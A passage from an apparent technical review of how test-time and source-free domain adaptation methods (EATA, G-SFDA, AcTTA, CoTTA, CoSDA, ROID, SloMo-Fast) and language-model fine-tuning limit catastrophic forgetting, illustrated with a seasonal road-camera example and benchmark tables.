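The penalty also needs images from the source domain or something close to it. Niu and colleagues tried sets of 200 to 3,000 images and found stable results with 300 or more, and they used 2,000 in their other experiments. They suggest selecting the images from the incoming stream, using a detector to exclude unfamiliar inputs. A camera installed in December would capture few suitable images before spring, and if the detector let snowy images through, the importances would be calculated for the wrong domain. Niu and colleagues varied the number of images but not their quality. *AcTTA* drops the penalty from its version of EATA on the grounds that the penalty is not fully source-free.

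The supplier could avoid the problem by computing the importances before delivery and shipping them with the model. *SPARNet* does this with 2,000 source samples. It defines importance by how strongly a weight affects the squared length of the network's output, so it needs no labels or pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the penalty cut the error of SPARNet's entropy loss from 30.6 to 16.2 per cent. This is a much larger benefit on the target domain than EATA's penalty brought, but without the penalty SPARNet's loss did worse than merely re-estimating the normalisation statistics, which gave an error of 20.4 per cent. The penalty probably helped by stopping the model from training on its own mistakes for too long. *SPARNet* gives no source accuracy, so the penalty's effect on forgetting is unknown.

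A model can stay near its source weights and still become overconfident. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested EATA with a vision transformer on the same fifteen kinds of damage without resets. Accuracy rose from 39.8 to 62.6 per cent, but calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 7.5 to 14.6 points. Their new version keeps the Fisher regulariser but changes the training objective. It trains a randomly thinned copy of the network to agree with the full one, and lowers the copy's confidence on pictures where the two choose different classes. This reached 66.7 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 5.1 points. But these runs are short, and EATA with a vision transformer did worse than the unadapted model on the CCC streams, which are ten times as long.

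Setting β is difficult without source labels, since the model forgets if β is too low and cannot adapt if it is too high. Researchers can see both effects because they have labelled source images, but the camera's owner would have to accept a value chosen on someone else's benchmark.

### Channel masks and blocked gradients

G-SFDA, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2021, prevents certain weight changes in part of the network, whereas a penalty only discourages them. It gives each domain a mask, a list of values close to 0 or 1 that switch the classifier's input feature channels off or on.

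Suppose there are four channels. The source mask, for summer pictures, is (1, 1, 0, 0), so they use channels 1 and 2. The target mask, for winter pictures, is (0, 1, 1, 0), so they use channels 2 and 3. During adaptation to winter, the method multiplies the gradient for each channel by one minus its source mask value. Channels 1 and 2 therefore keep their source weights in both the last layer of the feature extractor and the classifier, even though winter predictions use channel 2. Channel 4 is off for winter and gets no gradient, so only the weights for channel 3 change.

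The supplier has to prepare for this by training both masks on the source data, with an extra term that keeps them sparse, and training the source model with each mask in place. A company that receives an ordinary model cannot add the masks afterwards in the same way. A supplier that expects several target domains has to train a mask for each in advance.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on held-out source images as well as on the target.

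| Accuracy (%) | VisDA, source | VisDA, target | Office-Home, source | Office-Home, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 99.6 | 48.1 | 83.9 | 59.2 |
| SHOT | 75.7 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| G-SFDA without masks | 72.1 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| G-SFDA, true domain label | 90.4 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| G-SFDA, estimated domain label | 90.4 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

The comparison with and without masks is the most informative, because both versions use the same training loss. With the masks, source accuracy was 18.3 points higher on VisDA and 9.4 points higher on Office-Home, and target accuracy on VisDA was 10.4 points higher. Without them, the model still gave neighbouring pictures the same label, but for two of the twelve classes that label was always wrong. Protecting source knowledge can therefore help the model learn the target, at least when the model needs that knowledge to tell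 similar classes apart.

The remaining loss on VisDA was again mostly in vehicles. The loss on buses was only 0.9 points, compared with 64 for SHOT. Losses on cars, motorcycles, trains and trucks were between 19 and 31 points each and together made up almost nine tenths of the total. The masks cover only the last two layers. The normalisation layers earlier in the network still adapt, and every source image passes through them.

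Reserving channels for earlier domains also leaves less capacity for new ones. On Office-Home, Yang and colleagues adapted models to three target styles in turn, supplying the domain label at test time. Accuracy on the source style fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 points over the whole sequence. But accuracy on the last style, learned while the masks of all the earlier domains were blocking updates, was 2.5 to 6.0 points lower than when a model adapted to that style directly from the source.

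### The same masks on harder domains

Feng and colleagues confirmed G-SFDA's advantage on the two easier benchmarks. On Office-Home it lost 3.5 points of source accuracy versus 11.7 for SHOT, and on VisDA it lost 8.4 versus 15.5, with nearly identical target accuracy. They measured source accuracy on images that the models had trained on.

DomainNet, which has a proper test set, gave a different picture. Each row is an average over the five possible sources.

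| Target | Gain on target, SHOT | Loss on source, SHOT | Gain on target, G-SFDA | Loss on source, G-SFDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15.5 | 24.8 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Paintings | 10.9 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Clip art | 13.6 | 22.1 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Sketches | 8.5 | 23.3 | 5.4 | 19.5 |
| Infographics | 2.1 | 24.9 | 1.0 | 19.3 |
| Quickdraw | 3.6 | 53.1 | 2.2 | 49.2 |

With quickdraw as the target, models using the masks still lost 49 points of source accuracy on average, only four fewer than SHOT. A model trained on clip art lost 66 points with the masks, more than the 57 it lost with SHOT. Feng and colleagues note that G-SFDA relies on the domain label for each test image, so these losses did not come from the model guessing the wrong mask.

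Over all thirty pairs, G-SFDA lost 19.5 points of source accuracy and gained 5.0 points of target accuracy, while SHOT lost 28.1 and gained 9.0. G-SFDA's masks therefore lost more source accuracy for each point gained, about 3.9 points against 3.1. On this benchmark, the masks mainly reduced forgetting at the expense of adaptation. The results on Office-Home and VisDA, where target accuracy held up, made this trade-off look better than it is in general.

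The quickdraw result is most likely due to the inner normalisation layers, which are unprotected and have to change a great deal because black line drawings have very different statistics from photographs. Photographs then reach the reserved channels in a form that the weights there were not trained on, so keeping those weights fixed does not help. Restoring the source statistics before the test would show how much of the 49 points came from the changed layers, but neither team ran that check on DomainNet.

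### Training fewer parameters

Tent and EATA train only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, which leaves almost all the parameters unchanged. This restriction alone does not prevent forgetting, as Tent's collapse and the losses measured by Rusak and colleagues show. Each scale multiplies a whole channel for every picture, so changing a few parameters can change the network's behaviour on every picture.

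*AcTTA* adapts the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. The most common one, ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. AcTTA gives each function a movable centre c and two extra slopes, one for inputs well below the centre and one for inputs well above it. All three start at zero, so the source model is initially unchanged. Suppose snow lowers a useful signal from 0.2 to −0.3. ReLU would turn it into zero, and no gradient would flow back through it. With c at −0.5, the function subtracts c from the signal and passes on 0.2.

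To test forgetting, *AcTTA* adapted a small network to the fifteen types of image corruption in CIFAR-100-C, one after another, and measured its error on clean images after each.

| Error (%) | Clean images, after the first kind | Clean images, after the fifteenth | Damaged images, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics only | 27.7 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| Tent | 26.7 | 48.4 | 40.9 |
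| AcTTA with Tent's loss | 28.4 | 28.3 | 34.9 |

Tent lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy over 150,000 images and ended up worse on damaged images than a model in which nothing was trained. When the same loss was used to train the activation functions instead, clean accuracy was the same at the end as after the first kind of damage, and the model adapted better to the damage.

The difference may come from more than the choice of parameters. In convolutional networks, AcTTA normally freezes the scales and shifts and adapts about half of the activation functions, with a learning rate around ten times the usual one. Larger steps usually increase forgetting, so the low forgetting here is encouraging. *AcTTA* attributes it to adapting only the activation functions, which preserves what the pre-trained weights encode. However, the paper does not report the clean error of the unadapted source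 model with its stored statistics, so the 28.3 per cent cannot be compared with the error of the model as supplied. The stream is also short compared with that of the CCC benchmark.

Letting more of the network adapt was harmful here too. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 34.1 per cent when half of the activation functions adapted and 45.0 when all of them did, close to the unadapted model's 46.8. In a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, adapting a quarter of the activation functions gave an error of 51.4 per cent and adapting all of them gave 65.8, worse than the unadapted model's 62.1. The best share varied between networks, and the owner of a deployed camera has no labelled images for finding it.

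Prompts and adapters restrict the update differently, by adding new parameters and freezing all the old ones. A prompt is a set of learned values that enters the network along with the picture. An adapter is a small trainable layer placed between the existing ones. Removing either restores the source model exactly, whereas a model whose own weights have changed can be restored only from a saved copy. While the prompt or adapter is in place, though, it also affects how the network processes summer pictures, so the model's behaviour on them can change even though its original weights are frozen, as the inner layers of G-SFDA showed.

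### Little forgetting without a penalty

Some adapted models hardly forget, so a safeguard adds little. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to severe Gaussian noise, one image at a time. Their method reduces the influence of uncertain images but still uses them, whereas EATA discards them. The researchers then tested the adapted model on the clean ImageNet validation images.

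| Accuracy (%) | Noisy images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| EATA | 24.9 | 79.8 |
| REALM, no penalty | 26.1 | 79.6 |

REALM lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 8.1 on noisy images. When Seto and colleagues added the Fisher regulariser with EATA's settings, clean accuracy did not change, but accuracy on noisy images fell by an amount they do not report. The regulariser could save at most 0.4 points of clean accuracy, so even a small loss on noisy images would make it a poor choice for a camera that sees mostly winter pictures.

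The result is probably due in large part to how gently the model adapted. Seto and colleagues scaled down the learning rate to suit single pictures and did not update the last block of the network. Group normalisation also keeps no running statistics that could drift towards the noise. But gentle settings do not guarantee stability. Plain Tent scored 2.5 per cent on the same kind of network with the same noise, so the reduced influence of uncertain pictures matters too.

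This test used one model and one kind of damage, with no sequence of domains, and Seto and colleagues expect that the penalty may be necessary on other datasets. The penalty seems to help more when the weights would otherwise move far. Over a single kind of noise they move little, and the penalty mostly hinders adaptation. Over millions of images it can determine whether the model keeps working, as on the medium CCC split, where EATA did far better than ETA, the same method without the penalty.

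### Why not keep the source model?

These methods all try to make one set of weights work on both source and target data. The obvious alternative is to store the source model, adapt a copy, and send each picture to the right one. The source model then forgets nothing, and the copy can adapt without restriction.

A perfect switch between the source model and the SHOT model would also have beaten G-SFDA's masks on the benchmarks used to test them. On VisDA, the switch would score 99.6 per cent on the source and 82.2 on the target, a harmonic mean of 90.1, compared with 87.6 for G-SFDA with true domain labels. On Office-Home, it would score 83.9 on the source and 70.8 on the target, compared with 81.8 and 70.8 for the masks.

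Yang and colleagues want memory to grow more slowly than the number of domains, and Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to storing a separate model for each domain. This objection is weak for the road camera. At the size of Liang, Hu and Feng's VisDA model, storing one model for each season would take about 690 megabytes. If adaptation changes only scales and shifts, each domain's copy of them needs less than two megabytes. EATA already keeps the source values of every weight it adapts, because its penalty measures the distance from them. The objection is stronger for a device with hundreds of domains or very little storage.

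The stronger reply is that the domain label is missing. Choosing by date would give the right model in most weeks but the wrong one on a mild, clear day in January. In a gradually changing stream, even the number of domains may be unclear.

But G-SFDA has the same problem, because it has to choose a mask. It does this with a domain classifier trained on stored images. Yang and colleagues stored 130 images in all for Office-Home, and 64 from each domain, including the source, for VisDA. Reducing this to 16 per domain on VisDA lowered source accuracy from 90.4 to 89.0 per cent and target accuracy from 84.4 to 83.6, so the classifier can work with few images, but it still needs some. A company that is not allowed to see the medical or facial images its model was trained on may not be allowed to store 64 of them either. The statistics that DOSE records would be easier to share, since they take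 up a few kilobytes and contain no images.

Such a classifier could switch between whole models. On VisDA, the switch could send about 9 per cent of the pictures from each domain to the wrong model and still match the harmonic mean of 87.3 that G-SFDA reached with estimated labels, assuming those pictures are no harder than the rest. Synthetic and real images are easy to tell apart, but summer and winter pictures of the same road would be harder to distinguish.

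Masks have one practical advantage over two models, which is that each picture needs only one pass through the network. G-SFDA's classifier uses features the network has already computed, and the mask applies only after that point. Using the same features to choose between two models would require a second pass, through the source model, for every picture that turned out to be from summer. For a camera that must produce results many times a second, that extra computation may matter more than the storage.

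## Trials of methods that rehearse what the original model knew

The camera's owner has no summer pictures to replay, but does have the summer model. The owner can run this model, called the teacher, on each winter picture and train the adapting model, called the student, to match the teacher's answers.

In its simplest form, this arrangement prevents the student from learning as well as forgetting. The gradient of the student's loss with respect to each class score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is zero as long as both networks have the same weights and receive the same picture. In the two-weight model, a frozen copy of the source weights would label the target input cos t, which the student already predicts, so the weights would never change. A useful method has to make the teacher's targets differ from the student's predictions, for example by giving the two networks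 different versions of a picture or by sharpening the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher's answers also cover only winter pictures. Training the student to match them limits how far its answers on those pictures can drift, but it protects accuracy on summer pictures only to the extent that the network processes the two kinds of picture alike.

### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration

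*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoTTA, which adapts all of a network's weights online, taking four steps for each batch.

1. The frozen source model classifies each picture. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the teacher's own prediction becomes the training target. Otherwise the teacher classifies 32 randomly altered copies of the picture, and the target is the average of those predictions.
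2. The student takes one gradient step on the loss −Σ y′ ln y, where y′ is the target probability of each class and y is the student's.
3. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ, following θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ. The usual value of α is 0.999.
4. Each student weight returns to its source value with probability p, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.01.

The source weights substitute for the missing data. After each update, random restoration resets each weight to its source value with probability p = 0.01. If every update moved a weight by the same amount, the weight would stay, on average, within 99 updates' worth of its source value, however long the stream. The teacher, which makes the final predictions, averages over many students restored in this way.

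Wang and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time, running each version through the fifteen kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C without resets. Gaussian noise came first in the stream, brightness eleventh and contrast twelfth.

| Error (%) | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Contrast | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 72.3 | 9.3 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 28.1 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
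| Tent | 24.8 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher and altered copies | 24.5 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| Full CoTTA, with restoration | 24.3 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

Restoration made almost no difference on the first kind of damage, but cut the error by 1.9 points on brightness and 3.0 on contrast. This is what we would expect if restoration repairs harm that builds up over the stream. Brightened pictures are also the closest to clean ones here, since the unadapted model does best on them. Without restoration, adaptation did not improve results on them.

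They also tested CoTTA on street scenes, using a model trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel. The model went through fog, night, rain and snow ten times, with 400 images of each condition per round. Scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. On fog, CoTTA scored 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the tenth, while Tent fell from 69.0 to 61.8. The unadapted model scored 69.1.

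Unlike those two tests, the one Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) ran in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* includes images from the source domain. They alternated each kind of damage in ImageNet-C with 50,000 clean images, and the model adapted on those too. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose steadily from round to round, so it did forget on a larger benchmark, even under a lenient protocol.

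CoTTA is also vulnerable to confident mistakes. If the source model classifies a snow-covered stop sign as a yield sign with high confidence, CoTTA skips the altered copies and trains on the teacher's prediction for the unaltered image. Restoration then brings back some of the weights that caused the mistake.

### How long an averaged teacher remembers

A teacher that follows the student eventually gets to where the student went. If every update moves the student the same distance in the same direction, the teacher trails it by at most α/(1 − α) updates, which is 999 for α = 0.999. The table gives the teacher's movement as a share of the student's after streams of three lengths, in batches of 64.

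| Stream | Updates | α = 0.999 | α = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of damage in ImageNet-C | 781 | 31% | 4% |
| All fifteen kinds | 11,719 | 91% | 41% |
| One CCC run | 117,188 | 99% | 91% |

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the student's errors enter the teacher, the teacher's labels get worse, and the student then learns from those labels. This helps explain why CoTTA did well on the older sequence and collapsed on CCC.

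Their remedy is to set α to 1, which keeps the teacher frozen at the source weights, and to take the final answer from the student. They tried this with two training losses and nothing else to stabilise the model. One is CoTTA's loss, and the other is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C twenty times | CCC medium |
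|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| CoTTA's loss, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| CoTTA's loss, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive loss, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive loss, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

Freezing the teacher prevented collapse in every long run. But with CoTTA's loss, the student did no better than a model that only re-estimates its normalisation statistics. The frozen teacher also re-estimates its statistics for each batch, so the student probably did little more than copy it. The student learned more only with the contrastive loss, which does not train it to reproduce the teacher's class predictions.

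Freezing the teacher in the full CoTTA method adds stability but can reduce accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent over twenty rounds of ImageNet-C, but raised it from 8.3 to 26.3 per cent on CCC. An owner would have to know how long the camera will run to choose between a frozen and an updated teacher. Slower averaging is not a safe compromise, because on CIFAR-10-C a teacher with α = 0.9999 became less accurate than the frozen one when the stream grew to a hundred rounds. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that the best α varies with the kind of damage and its severity.

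Sójka and colleagues also measured the share of pictures that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. This share stayed level throughout with a frozen teacher but rose in most experiments with an averaged teacher. It measures lost knowledge directly, though only on shifted pictures.

They then varied CoTTA's restoration probability, p, over the same long streams. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 53.5 per cent with no restoration and 24.8 per cent with p = 0.01. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 52.7 per cent with no restoration and highest, at 73.1 per cent, with p = 0.1. The gain that Wang and colleagues found on one pass through CIFAR-10-C is therefore a poor guide to the effect of restoration on other datasets and stream lengths.

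To test whether a frozen teacher still works when the source model is weak, Sójka and colleagues added random noise to the source weights before adaptation. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, but the versions with a frozen teacher declined about as fast as the originals or more slowly. They suggest this is because a frozen teacher makes the same mistakes throughout, while an averaged one can get worse. When the learning rate was chosen using true labels, the student did better than its frozen teacher in every test.

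### CoSDA: a teacher that changes once per pass

CoSDA, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea offline, where the model can go through the target set many times. At the start of each target domain, both networks are copies of the current model.

1. The teacher θ scores every picture X, and CoSDA sharpens the scores into a target p = softmax(h_θ(X)/τ), with τ = 0.07.
2. It blends pairs of pictures and their targets in the same proportion, X̃ = λXᵢ + (1 − λ)Xⱼ and p̃ = λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pⱼ, with a random λ between 0 and 1.
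3. The student ψ takes a gradient step on the difference between its answer for the blend and the blended target, minus a reward for varied predictions: KL(p̃ ‖ h_ψ(X̃)) − (a/B) Σ KL(h_ψ(X̃ᵢ) ‖ h̄).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, B is the number of pictures in the batch and h̄ is their average prediction. The weight a is 1 on most benchmarks and 0.1 on DomainNet, because the reward can mislead the model when many classes are similar. The reward does the same job as SHOT's first two terms. (The paper prints it with the opposite sign, which would reward collapse.)

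The teacher stays fixed during each pass through the data. After each pass, the rule θ ← mθ + (1 − m)ψ updates its weights, and the same rule updates its normalisation means and variances. The rate m rises from about 0.9 to 0.99 over the passes. After twenty passes, the teacher's initial weights still make up a little over a quarter of the average.

The teacher's old weights and its answers on target pictures replace the source data. Sharpening makes wrong answers more harmful. Suppose the source model mistakes a snow-covered stop sign for a yield sign, with a score gap of 0.5 between the two, or a 62 per cent probability of yield sign. Sharpening divides the gap by 0.07, which raises the target to 99.9 per cent. Blending pictures then softens the target. If a blend is 70 per cent stop sign and 30 per cent car, the student learns "70 per cent yield sign, 30 per cent car".

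Feng and colleagues removed the components in turn on VisDA, adapting from synthetic images to real photographs.

| Version | Target accuracy (%) | Source accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7 | 10.8 |
| No teacher | 64.9 | 85.4 |
| Teacher and student updated together | 84.2 | 24.6 |
| No blending | 82.5 | 8.7 |
| No reward for variety | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Neither blending nor the reward | 77.4 | 4.9 |

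Without a teacher, the model lost at least 86 points of source accuracy in eleven of the twelve classes and only half a point on planes, as would happen if it labelled nearly every synthetic picture a plane. Updating the teacher alongside the student lowered target accuracy by only 1.5 points but more than doubled the loss of source accuracy. If that version kept the same values of m, the original weights would have almost vanished from the average within the first hundred of VisDA's roughly 860 batches per pass. Unlike the slow teacher, blending and the variety reward helped the model adapt but slightly increased forgetting.

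On VisDA, DaC did better than CoSDA on both measures in the same framework, reaching 86.3 per cent and losing 10.1 points, without a slow teacher. CoSDA compares better on the other two benchmarks. The DomainNet figures below are averages over all thirty pairs of domains and use held-out source images.

| Method | Office-Home, target accuracy (%) | Office-Home, source lost | DomainNet, target gained | DomainNet, source lost |
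|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.5 | – | – | – |
| CoTTA | 61.7 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| CoSDA | 70.8 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| CoSDA with AaD | 71.1 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| SHOT | 71.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 28.1 |
| AaD | 73.0 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 30.7 |

On Office-Home, CoTTA lost only 0.4 points on the source because it gained only 1.2 on the target. CoSDA came within a third of a point of SHOT's target accuracy and lost about a quarter as much on the source. On DomainNet, CoSDA gained more than it lost, which none of the six methods in the earlier comparison did. CoSDA therefore keeps more source accuracy than SHOT but gives up about a point on the target.

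The trade-off is worse when the original model knows little about the target. In adaptation from photographs to quickdraw drawings, the original model scored 4.5 per cent on the drawings. CoSDA raised this to 6.0 per cent and lost 3 points on photographs, while SHOT reached 7.1 per cent and lost 69 points. The slow teacher mostly prevented forgetting that would have brought little gain. More improvement was possible from drawings to photographs, where SHOT rose from 5.2 to 33.6 per cent. CoSDA reached only 19.9 per cent and still lost 19.5 points on the drawings. Without the variety reward, training failed completely on most pairs that involve quickdraw.

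Forgetting less also helped the model learn later domains. In the sequence of five DomainNet targets, adding CoSDA to NRC improved backward transfer from −39.5 to −8.4 and raised accuracy on clip art, paintings and sketches by an average of 12.3 points.

### Averaging with the source weights

The teacher can be left out if the student's own weights keep moving back towards the source. ROID, Marsden and colleagues' method, does this after every update:

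θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, with α = 0.99.

CoTTA's averaged teacher drifts because it averages over the student's past weights, whereas ROID always averages with the fixed source weights θ₀. If each update moves a weight by d, the weight settles at a distance of αd/(1 − α) from its source value, which is 99d for α = 0.99. Random restoration with p = 0.01 gives the same limit on average, but it resets a few weights completely, while ROID pulls all of them back a little. Unlike the Fisher regulariser, ROID pulls every weight back equally strongly, so it needs no source-like images to estimate how important each weight is. It does need a copy of the source values of the weights it adapts, which are only the scales and shifts.

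Marsden and colleagues varied α on the fifteen kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

| α | Limit on movement, in updates | Error, ResNet-50 (%) | Error, vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.9975 | 399 | 57.0 | 46.7 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 58.4 | 47.4 |
| 0.99975 | 3,999 | 60.1 | 47.9 |

Errors on damaged images rise at both ends of the range, because a tight constraint stops the model from adapting and a loose one lets it drift. The choice of value makes little difference between 0.99 and 0.9975.

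In another experiment, they adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent to 40,000 images with one kind of damage, at two learning rates, and tested it on 10,000 other images with every kind of damage and with none. The higher rate improved accuracy on the same and similar kinds of damage but reduced it on other kinds and on clean images. Fine-tuning with true labels could also raise the error on other kinds of damage, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot be the whole cause of the forgetting. Adding the pull towards the source weights removed most of the harm in both cases. In the test that alternated damaged and clean images, ROID's error on clean images stayed close to the source model's and below EATA's.

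If the source model is wrong about the target, ROID's averaging keeps pulling the adapted model back towards the mistake. On drawings and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where an unadapted ResNet-50 gets 64 to 76 per cent wrong, the model did best without the averaging. The averaging also raised the error slightly, from 46.4 to 46.9 per cent, when all domains arrived mixed together. It helped most when the model saw one class at a time, cutting the error from 60.4 to 46.7 per cent by undoing one-sided updates. Continual momentum filtering (CMF) also works on the weights, and *SloMo-Fast* lists it among the remedies for forgetting across a series of domains.

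### Two teachers

SloMo-Fast uses two teachers, one meant for quick adaptation and the other for long memory. The fast teacher is a running average of the student, as in CoTTA. The slow teacher learns by gradient descent from class prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class. The student is trained to agree with both, and the final prediction is the sum of the student's and the slow teacher's.

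For each class, the method stores up to ten feature vectors from target pictures that the fast teacher classifies with low entropy. The pictures must also meet DeYO's condition that the prediction weakens when their content is scrambled. The class prototype is the average of these vectors, each weighted by one divided by its entropy, so a picture with an entropy of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with an entropy of 0.4. A snow-covered stop sign that the model confidently calls a yield sign would therefore weigh heavily in the "yield" prototype, and the slow teacher would then draw similar signs towards it. The scrambling test may not exclude such a picture, because the mistake could well depend on the sign's shape.

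The slow-teacher method had an average error of 34.7 per cent over eleven kinds of stream, against 36.3 for ROID and 42.1 for CoTTA. When domains recurred in cycles on ImageNet-C, its error was 51.9 per cent, against 54.6 for ROID. As new domains arrived, the slow teacher also lost accuracy on earlier ones more slowly than the other methods did. Those earlier domains were all targets, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model retained its original training domain.

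The prototypes in SloMo-Fast hold nothing from the source domain. The method instead protects source knowledge through random restoration, which it takes from CoTTA. Removing random restoration raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 14.9 to 16.1 per cent, about as much as removing any one of the losses that train the slow teacher.

### Synthesised source images

A generative model could replace the missing pictures more directly. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier methods use generative models to help align source and target features when the source data are absent. The camera's owner could train a generator to make pictures that the frozen summer model classifies confidently and that reproduce its stored normalisation statistics. The owner would then mix these pictures into the winter training, as in ordinary replay.

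The summer model's mistakes on winter pictures would not affect such images, because the generator never sees winter pictures. This is an advantage over every method above, since those methods all take their training targets from the model's answers on the new domain. However, the images would contain only what the weights and statistics record. A picture can satisfy both conditions without looking like a road, and accuracy on such pictures may not carry over to real summer scenes. Wang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues did not include a method of this kind in their comparisons, so they report no source loss for it to compare with CoSDA's or SHOT's.

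## Tests in language, speech, medical imaging and robotics

Nearly all the results so far come from networks that classify images and adapt without labels, where wrong pseudo-labels and large weight changes usually cause damage at the same time. In most language and speech experiments, the model learns from correct answers or from a checker that recognises them, so labelling mistakes can explain little of the forgetting.

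### Language models

A language model's developer first pre-trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trains it to follow instructions. A company that wants the model to handle insurance claims usually fine-tunes it again on its own labelled examples. The company has the model's weights but not the pre-training text, which could help limit forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on continued pre-training in which a small buffer of the original text kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to ten billion parameters.

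Researchers cannot test a model on everything it learned in pre-training, so they compare its scores on general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, as in the earlier experiments that gave easy examples more weight. This comparison can miss the loss of skills that the benchmarks do not cover.

*Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two three-billion-parameter models on worked solutions to four mathematics topics in sequence: algebra, counting and probability, geometry, and intermediate algebra. Neither plain fine-tuning nor the paper's method, Skill Schema Transport (SST), kept earlier examples. SST puts a short general procedure before each training question, which is meant to connect new problems to methods the model already knows. For the equation u/2 + 3 = 7, the procedure is to rewrite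 the relation, isolate the variable, solve and verify. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | After plain fine-tuning | After SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 45.0 | 26.6 | 40.3 |
| Counting and probability | 28.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Geometry | 22.3 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Average of the four topics | 26.3 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 63.0 | 7.6 | 39.2 |
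| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 |

Plain fine-tuning left the model worse on every topic except the last, and it nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer school word problems (GSM8K), although all the training was on mathematics. Even with SST, the average over the four topics was lower than the original model's. The other model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved on all four topics with plain fine-tuning, and its GSM8K score fell less, from 67.5 to 46.4 per cent.

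The paper's forgetting score is the fall from a topic's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over the first three topics. For Qwen it was 42.4 points with plain fine-tuning and 7.1 with SST, whose largest single drop was 8.7 points, on algebra. The final accuracies in the table are a safer guide, because the 42.4 is hard to reconcile with the other results. It implies that accuracy on the three topics peaked at an average of 64 per cent with plain fine-tuning, twice the original model's 32, and at 36 with SST. But when the researchers trained on one topic at a time, plain fine-tuning often gained less than SST.

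Some of the GSM8K loss may also be recoverable, because a model that has learned a new way of writing answers can fail a test it still has the knowledge to pass. Hou and colleagues describe research in which part of the measured forgetting was a loss of alignment with the task, while the model kept the underlying knowledge. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this loss.

Liu and colleagues also ran SST on the four topics in four different orders. No order caused a collapse, although accuracy on algebra varied. They did not repeat plain fine-tuning in different orders, so the test does not show whether order matters without a remedy. In the T5 experiment described earlier, order affected forgetting only in the smaller model.

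Training fewer parameters does not prevent forgetting in either language models or image classifiers. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA. Mixing in data that approximate the missing training data and penalising changes in the model's outputs together cut forgetting to less than a seventh without slowing learning. A stronger penalty removed almost all forgetting but made the model learn slightly less.

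### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker usually needs the right answer, so this method also relies on a form of label.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and with none of the original data. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning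 hardly changed scores on the unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark scores much more, especially after training on mathematics.

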